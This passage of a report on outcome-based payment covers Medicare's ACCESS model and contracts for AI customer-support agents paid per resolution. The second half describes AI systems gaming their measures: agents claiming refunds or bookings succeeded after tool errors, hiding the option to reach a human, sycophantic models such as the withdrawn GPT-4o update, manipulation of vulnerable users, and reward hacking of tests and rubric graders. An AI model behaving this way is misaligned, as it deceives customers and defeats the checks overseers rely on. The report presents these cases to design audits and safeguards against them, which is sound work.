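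A second rule discourages duplicate care. If more than 10% of patients start certain competing services elsewhere, such as a new course of physical therapy for the same pain, CMS can cut the payment by up to a quarter. If both rules call for a reduction, CMS applies only the larger one. Patients can still see anyone, but the rule gives organisations a reason to discourage them from going elsewhere.

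An organisation whose success rate is between 25% and 50% earns $288 for each additional success, twice Medicare's full payment for a patient. Outside that range, an additional success earns nothing. An organisation at 60% would therefore have little financial reason to help its remaining patients, except that CMS plans to publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were.

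Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* reports that some providers think the payments for the depression and anxiety track are too low. At $15 a month, including the patient's share, an organisation can't pay for much of a therapist's time, so the price favours software.

### What counts as getting better

All patients in the track complete both the PHQ-9 for depression, which runs from 0 to 27, and the GAD-7 for anxiety, which runs from 0 to 21. Higher scores are worse. Patients have to meet a target on each questionnaire. If they start at 10 or above, they have to improve by 5 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7. If they start below 10, they have to stay below 10.

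Targets based on each patient's starting point reduce the incentive to avoid severe cases, as CMS intends. But they can produce odd results. A patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 20 to 15 meets the target but still has fairly severe depression, while one whose score falls from 12 to 8 misses it despite ending below the level required to enter the track.

The pain track has a different questionnaire for each part of the body. For lower back pain, disability has to fall by 8 points on a 100-point scale. Patients also rate the intensity of their pain from 0 to 10, but this rating can rise by up to 2 points. A patient whose pain has gone from 5 to 7 can count as a success if she reports that she can do more. That may be reasonable, since treatment for chronic pain often aims to restore activity, but someone who reads only the success rate might assume the pain had eased.

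Patients with pain in several places answer two questionnaires, one on physical function and one on how much pain interferes with life. Each score has to improve by at least 2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. If each questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90, measurement error alone would make about a third of unchanged patients appear to improve by that much on a given questionnaire. If the errors were independent, about 11% would appear to improve on both.

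CMS plans to check whether its targets match what patients consider meaningful. At the end of the year, each patient in these two tracks also rates how much they have changed, from "very much improved" to "very much worse". For now, the organisation only has to submit this rating. CMS will compare the ratings with the changes in score, much as researchers do to estimate a minimal important difference, and may then revise the targets.

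A larger problem is that many patients would improve without treatment. Harvey Whiteford and colleagues (2013) pooled studies of people with untreated depression and estimated that 53% recovered within a year. Older people with a long history of depression may do worse, and ACCESS also requires organisations to meet the anxiety target and provide complete data. Even so, an organisation could earn a large part of the payment for recoveries it did not cause.

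### Missing answers, early reports and audits

ACCESS treats missing answers much more strictly than Medicare's programme for hip and knee replacements. If a required final score is missing or late, the patient counts as a failure. Patients who leave or stop responding stay in the calculation, but those who move out of the area or lose eligibility do not.

Suppose 1,000 patients enrol, 200 stop responding, and 440 of the other 800 meet their targets. The success rate among those 800 is 55%, which would earn full payment. The ACCESS rule counts the missing 200 as failures, so the rate falls to 44% and the organisation earns 88% of full payment. The rule probably understates how many patients got better, but it gives the organisation a strong reason to keep in touch with them. CMS set the threshold as low as 50% partly to allow for people who drop out.

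The rules on timing are weaker. CMS originally planned to require a final score at the end of the year, even if the patient had met the target earlier, so that it would pay only for improvements that lasted. Under the current rules, an organisation in either PROM track can submit a successful final score up to 180 days early, and a later decline doesn't cancel the success.

This resembles the freedom that the job-training agencies had. Suppose a patient hasn't improved, but her answers vary enough that she has a 10% chance of meeting the target on any given day. If the organisation asks her six times, a month apart, and submits the first result that meets the target, her chance of counting as a success rises from 10% to 47% (1 − 0.9⁶), assuming her answers vary independently. CMS still collects scores every quarter and could notice if many patients relapse soon after an early report, but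 it uses those later scores only for monitoring and evaluation.

CMS has paid more attention to falsification and altered questions. Blood pressure readings have to come directly from an approved device, and staff can't type them in. Organisations can't change a questionnaire's wording, answer options or order, and they can't preselect answers. CMS will ask for screenshots of what patients see, and it can audit organisations at random or because their data look unusual. It can also take back payments if an organisation can't back up a score with evidence.

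These checks can establish that a patient chose an answer, but they can't show whether a friendly coach had just told her how well she was doing. The organisation that earns the money also collects the answers. Having an independent caller repeat the questionnaire with a small random sample of patients would be a better check, at modest cost.

### A control group from the beginning

ACCESS has a randomised control group, which is a great advantage over the British scheme and the readmissions penalty. When a patient tries to enrol, CMS randomly decides whether she can join. In the first year, nine out of ten patients can. The rest go into the control group, where they keep all their usual Medicare services but can't join that track for 12 months. Organisations have to explain this before they check whether a patient is eligible. Because CMS assigns the patients, organisations can't steer easier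 ones into the programme and harder ones into the control group.

The uneven split makes the comparison less precise. With 10,000 patients and success rates near 50%, a 90:10 split gives a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for an even split. CMS would need nearly three times as many patients to match the even split's precision. That is feasible in a national programme, and the uneven split lets most applicants receive the service.

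Medicare's payment records will cover the use and cost of care in both groups. Symptoms are harder to compare, because organisations collect questionnaires only from the patients they treat. CMS also plans to use surveys in the evaluation, but these will have to reach people in the control group, who may have little interest in answering. CMS may change the split or end the randomisation in later years.

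The control group is used only in the evaluation and doesn't affect payments. If 55% of treated patients and 52% of the control group improved, the organisations would still earn the full amount, although their care had helped only about three patients in a hundred. CMS could then raise the threshold, but it would already have paid for improvements that would have happened without the care.

### Expansion before the first results

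The model has grown quickly. *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that CMS accepted 160 organisations for the launch, and that private insurers covering 165 million people have pledged to adopt similar payments. By late November, CMS was mailing letters about the model to people on Medicare, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) by NCPA, an association of community pharmacists.

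On September 15, ten weeks after the launch, CMS announced four more tracks, which will start in spring 2027 and cover heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). CMS will also extend the payment period for chronic pain, which had been limited to one year.

The first patients won't complete a full year until July 2027, so CMS chose to expand the model before it could know whether the original tracks work. Organisations can submit early scores from January, but these will come disproportionately from patients who have already met their targets, so they will be poor evidence of how other patients are doing.

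## Protecting the measures from vendors, agents and training

Hospitals and job-training agencies have raised their scores without helping anyone, and an agent's vendor could do the same if the shop pays it for each resolution. The agent's replies can also make an unsolved problem look solved, and training can reinforce such replies even if nobody at the vendor wants them.

### Three ways to raise a score

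The vendor usually writes the definition of a resolution, and much of its profit depends on the wording. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that costs $0.10 per conversation to run and earns $0.99 per resolution. With 10,000 conversations a month, the vendor makes a gross profit of $2,960 if the agent resolves 40% of them and $1,475 if it resolves 25%. Running costs are the same at both rates, so each percentage point is worth $99. A looser definition that counted another 500 conversations as resolved would earn the vendor an extra $495 a month without any change to the agent.

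A vendor can also influence which requests the agent gets. The shop's agent solves 65% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones, or 54.5% overall. If the vendor's software sent half the hard requests straight to staff and left them out of the count, the rate would rise to 58.8%, even though the agent would solve 450 fewer problems a month. A vendor that runs the survey can also send it only to customers who typed "thanks".

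The agent can raise the score through what it tells customers. It might make the option to reach a human hard to find, say a refund went through when the payment tool returned an error, or end the chat with "I'd really appreciate five stars". *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an analysis of real coding sessions that found agents misreporting success and weakening the checks on their work.

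Such behaviour can come from the vendor's instructions or from training, which reinforces whatever scores well. If a phrase happens to discourage customers from asking for a human, and the score counts silence as success, training will make the phrase more common. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a team can also tune a system to its grader just by trying many sets of instructions and keeping the one with the best score.

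The remedy depends on the cause. A fine gives the vendor a reason to behave better, but the agent won't change until the vendor finds and corrects the fault.

### When developers trained on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

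The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed these changes had together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably made the shift worse. This was an early assessment, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. An A/B test is a sound way to compare two versions, but this one measured ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that was too eager to please would do well. OpenAI said it would now block a launch over concerns like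 the testers', even if the A/B results looked good.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced more extreme behaviour in simulations. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used simulated users to rate its replies. They trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version. The experiments used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: therapy-style chats, bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions.

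The booking setting is the closest to the shop's. The agent tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down if the agent mentioned the error, so the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The agent stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. A shop's agent could similarly persuade a customer that a $60 refund isn't worth the trouble.

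In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also ran a test in which only 2% of users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users and encouraged their harmful habits, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An audit could also miss this. If an agent misled 2% of the shop's customers, a random sample of 400 chats would include about eight misleading ones, which the auditors could easily mistake for ordinary errors.

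The researchers designed the simulated users' feedback to be exploitable, and even the largest model they tested was small by current standards. The experiments therefore show what can result from training on approval, but not how often it does.

### What users approve of now

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* looked for a similar problem in real conversations with Claude, using automated classifiers to find those that might lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgment or act against their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

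Ratings were well below average when the transcript showed signs that a user had acted on the AI's advice against their own values. These users often expressed regret, for example after sending a partner a message Claude had written. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

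The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and provides a reward for training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers, and the researchers selected the replies that the preference model scored highest. This selection barely changed the share of risky replies. This result is more reassuring than the raw ratings, perhaps because the developers had trained the preference model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones.

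Two other studies from 2026 asked people to judge assistants that differed in manner. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and tested each version's accuracy when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. They then randomly assigned about 400 people to the versions. Half discussed policy questions, and half got feedback on emails they had written.

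| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | No significant difference from the sycophantic versions |
| Told to agree and validate | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

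The fourth version, which was mildly sycophantic, also got ratings similar to the ordinary version's. The accuracy figures come from a separate test, so users may have disliked the first version's bluntness rather than its accuracy. The final emails were about equally good with every version, so the more accurate assistant gave no measurable benefit on that task. Still, a developer choosing between these versions by users' ratings would have rejected the most accurate one.

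In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. The two studies had different results on whether extra flattery increases approval, possibly because people notice the difference more when they try several assistants in a row. Neither study involved a task like a refund. But Amazon's study of customer-service agents found that satisfaction didn't predict whether the task had succeeded, so a shop has little reason to let its vendor train the agent on star ratings.

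### Training on automatic checks

A developer could train on completed tasks instead, but models trained on automatic checks learn to satisfy the check, which isn't always the same as doing the task. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in a way the developer didn't intend.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current agents take such shortcuts. It gave seven agents tables of data and asked each to write a program that made predictions from them. In one task, the practice data and the public test data came from the same sources, so a program could look up part of each answer instead of predicting it. Looking up answers raised the public score but didn't work on hidden data from new sources.

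Two AI judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of the runs on average. Half the runs included an explicit rule against such shortcuts, but their rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% for the rest. With the rule, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose. In most of the runs with reward hacking, the agent's notes named the shortcut or questioned the method, so the agent had noticed the problem.

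The researchers planted a tempting shortcut in every task, so 57% is not the rate to expect in ordinary work. On a task where the data contained nothing to predict, the rate was 16.3%. Newer models may also behave differently, though Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models do this more or less often.

A model can learn to exploit a language model that grades against a rubric, just as it can exploit a fixed check. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded a model's answers during training, and a panel of stronger models checked the grades. Among criteria that the grader had newly begun to mark as met, the share that the panel rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A stronger grader reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

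### Why ratings drift upward

Ratings can also become less informative without any training, because raters become more lenient. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and then rate them. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces.

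About two-thirds of the rise in freelancers' ratings was inflation. To test whether the freelancers had improved, the researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the employer's written comments, then applied it to later reviews. Actual ratings rose by 0.90 stars over the period, but the ratings predicted from the comments rose by only 0.29. Employers who wrote that the work was "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

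The marketplace then began asking employers a second question, whether they would hire the person again, and hid the answers from freelancers and other employers. About 15% said they probably or definitely wouldn't, while fewer than 4% gave a public rating of three stars or less. Among those who said they definitely wouldn't, 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars. Over the next nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose.

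In March 2015, the marketplace started publishing each freelancer's average private score. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. Private scores began to rise anyway, and the written comments didn't improve to match. The gap between the two started at about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and grew by about 0.01 points a month.

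Filippas and colleagues think employers didn't want to harm the freelancers. In their model, an employer hides a bad experience if

b ≤ c × w

where b is the value the employer places on honesty, w is what a bad rating would cost the freelancer, and c is the share of that cost the employer feels. If a bad rating costs the freelancer $50 and the employer minds a tenth of that, honesty has to be worth more than $5. Keeping scores private makes w close to zero, and hiding the employer's name removes the fear of retaliation but not the guilt.

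On this account, ratings should be less inflated when a low rating doesn't seem to hurt anyone, so customers may rate a support agent more honestly than a freelancer. That could change if the agent says that its rating matters, or if customers think a member of staff will be blamed. The shop can reduce the pressure to be generous by keeping individual answers from the vendor and by asking whether the refund arrived, since kindness is less likely to affect that answer than a star rating.

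### Safeguards and their limits

An independent survey collector stops the vendor from choosing whom to survey, unless the vendor supplies the contact list. It could then leave out the worst chats, so the shop should draw the sample from its own log of everything the agent handled. An independent collector also protects the vendor, because a shop that pays per resolution saves money whenever a customer says the problem isn't solved.

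Asking customers a week later catches false claims they have discovered by then, such as a promised refund that never came. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the lie about the booking earned a good rating because the simulated user rated the agent before finding out. The ratings of Claude suggest that waiting won't help when people still believe the false claim. People who regretted sending a message rated the conversation lower, but people who had come to believe something false did not. After a longer wait, customers also forget more details and fewer of them reply.

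Fixed definitions make one month comparable with the next. If a language model does the grading, the definition has to include the model's version and full instructions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of medical note-taking software in which changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the grader confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. But a fixed definition keeps its loopholes, and it can become outdated when customers make new kinds of requests. When the shop has to change a definition, it can use the old and new ones side by side for a month and report both results.

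The shop should also keep one measure that never affects pay or training. For example, it could phone 200 random customers each quarter and keep their individual answers from the vendor. Prasad and colleagues used hidden data similarly. On the task scored by accuracy, typical runs with reward hacking scored 25 percentage points lower on the hidden data than on the public test, while those without it scored half a point lower.

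Such a measure is hard to keep separate. If the vendor sees the results and revises the agent to improve them, the measure becomes another target, and Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that switching to new test cases doesn't prevent this by itself. But collecting the results is pointless if the shop never acts on them. A reasonable compromise is to use the calls only to decide whether something needs investigating, and to tell the vendor only what was decided.

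### How large a penalty has to be

Random audits are the main protection against false billing. The auditors must draw from all billed conversations, including those an automated grader passed. In one evaluation that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, AI judges passed at least 89% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. The shop should also hide the grader's verdicts from the auditors, as in its first audit. In a study of breast-cancer screening, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

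Suppose a false resolution earns the vendor $0.99 and auditors check 2% of billed conversations. A false resolution then has a 2% chance of leading to a penalty, so the vendor gains nothing on average if

0.02 × penalty ≥ $0.99

The penalty therefore has to be at least $49.50. It has to be higher if the auditors miss some false resolutions:

penalty ≥ gain ÷ (share audited × share of false resolutions the auditors recognise)

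If the auditors recognise four out of five, the figure rises to about $62. At $2 per resolution, it would be $100 even with perfect auditors.

A $50 penalty for a $0.99 error is proportionate because each audited conversation represents 50 billed ones. The shop's auditors would check 140 of the 7,000 billed conversations and find about 36 unsolved. The vendor would then owe about $1,800, which is roughly what it earned that month from unsolved conversations. The penalty therefore returns the money without punishing the vendor. To deter deliberate fraud, the shop would need something stronger, such as the right to end the contract.

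The monthly charge would vary by chance by about $500 in either direction. Over a year, the errors would mostly cancel out, leaving a margin of about 8%. Auditing only 1% would halve the work, but the penalty would have to double to $99, and the monthly charge could vary by about $700.

### Combining measures

No single measure covers everything the shop cares about, so it needs a rule for combining them. Suppose it wants an agent that solves problems and also lets customers reach a human when they ask. It compares three agents, each with 10,000 conversations a month:

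| | Agent D | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Customers who reached a human when they asked | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| Weighted score (70% solved, 30% reached a human) | 74.0 | 74.0 | 64.7 |
| Minimum standards (60% solved, 90% reached a human) | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Paid $0.99 per solved problem, with a veto below 90% reaching a human | $0 | $6,435 | $4,950 |

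The weighted score hides agent D's main fault. Agent D ties with agent E even though it leaves 40% of the customers who want a human without one. A model can learn to exploit such a score during training. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of medical consultations in which the reward added up points for separate items. The model could delay the crucial instruction, such as to call an ambulance, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Weights make sense only where the shop would accept a loss on one measure for a gain on another, such as a slightly longer chat for a clearer explanation.

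Minimum standards prevent that trade, but they give the vendor no reason to do better than the minimum. They also let a small difference decide whether the agent passes or fails. If 92% of customers who ask for a human reach one, and the shop checks 140 such requests a month, the agent would miss a 90% minimum by chance in about 15% of months. The shop could reduce this risk by using three months of data to judge whether the agent meets the standard.

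For the support agent, it works best to pay the vendor on one measure and withhold payment if the vendor fails a second. The vendor then has a reason to solve more problems but can't profit by hiding the option to reach a human. The decision to withhold payment should depend on facts in the log or the ledger, because a shop that could block payment based on its own opinion would have a reason to game the measure. The shop should suspend payment only until the vendor fixes the problem, since a vendor that lost the payment for good early in the quarter would have nothing left to gain by improving.

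Satisfaction should have no place in the payment formula. The shop can still report it, because a sudden fall is worth investigating.

### Terms for the support agent

A contract for the shop's agent could include the following terms:

1. **Solved.** A conversation is solved if the customer has the result she asked for seven days later, according to the shop's records or, where no record can settle it, her own answer. For deliveries, the period ends a week after the goods are due.
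2. **Rate.** The vendor reports solved conversations as a share of all conversations the agent received, including those it passed to staff.
3. **Fee.** The shop pays $0.99 for each conversation that passes the agreed completion check. The vendor sends the bill after the seven days and removes any conversation whose customer has come back about the same problem by any channel.
4. **Audit.** Each month, an auditor whom both sides have approved checks a random 2% of billed conversations. The vendor credits the shop $49.50 for each one that was unsolved.
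5. **Veto.** The shop suspends payment if fewer than 90% of customers who ask for a human reach one, measured over three months. It pays the suspended fees once the vendor has fixed the problem.
6. **Conduct.** The agent tells customers how to reach a human, reports an action as done only after the tool has confirmed it, and never asks for a good rating.
7. **Survey.** An independent collector draws its sample from the shop's log and gives the vendor only totals.
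8. **Training.** The vendor may use failed audit cases to correct faults. It may not train the agent, or choose between versions, on customers' ratings or survey answers.
9. **Reserved measure.** The shop's quarterly phone calls don't affect the fee, and the vendor doesn't see individual answers.
10. **Changes.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, the agent's instructions or the completion check, except for urgent security fixes. After a major change, the auditor checks a new sample of both passed and failed conversations.

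The audit term needs a rule for cases the auditor can't settle. The simplest rule is to assume that the proportion of unsolved problems is the same in these cases as in the settled cases. This probably favours the vendor, since customers with unsolved problems were less likely to answer the shop's survey.

The vendor earned $6,930 a month under the old contract, and the audit credits would reduce that to about $5,130, so it will probably want a higher price. A price of $1.34 would restore its income, but the credit would then have to rise to $67. The shop would pay about as much as before, and the vendor could no longer earn more by closing chats without solving the problem.

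A small shop with 140 billed conversations a month can't rely on a 2% audit, because it would check only about three. It could instead audit a quarter of the conversations and set the credit at $3.96, four times the price.

If even that is too much work, a flat price per conversation may be safer. Rike and Buchanan report that most customers of Decagon, another company that sells support agents, choose to pay this way. The vendor then gains nothing by overstating how many problems it resolved, but it earns as much from a failure as from a success, and it earns twice if the customer has to come back. The shop could limit these repeat charges by paying only once for all conversations about the same problem within seven days.
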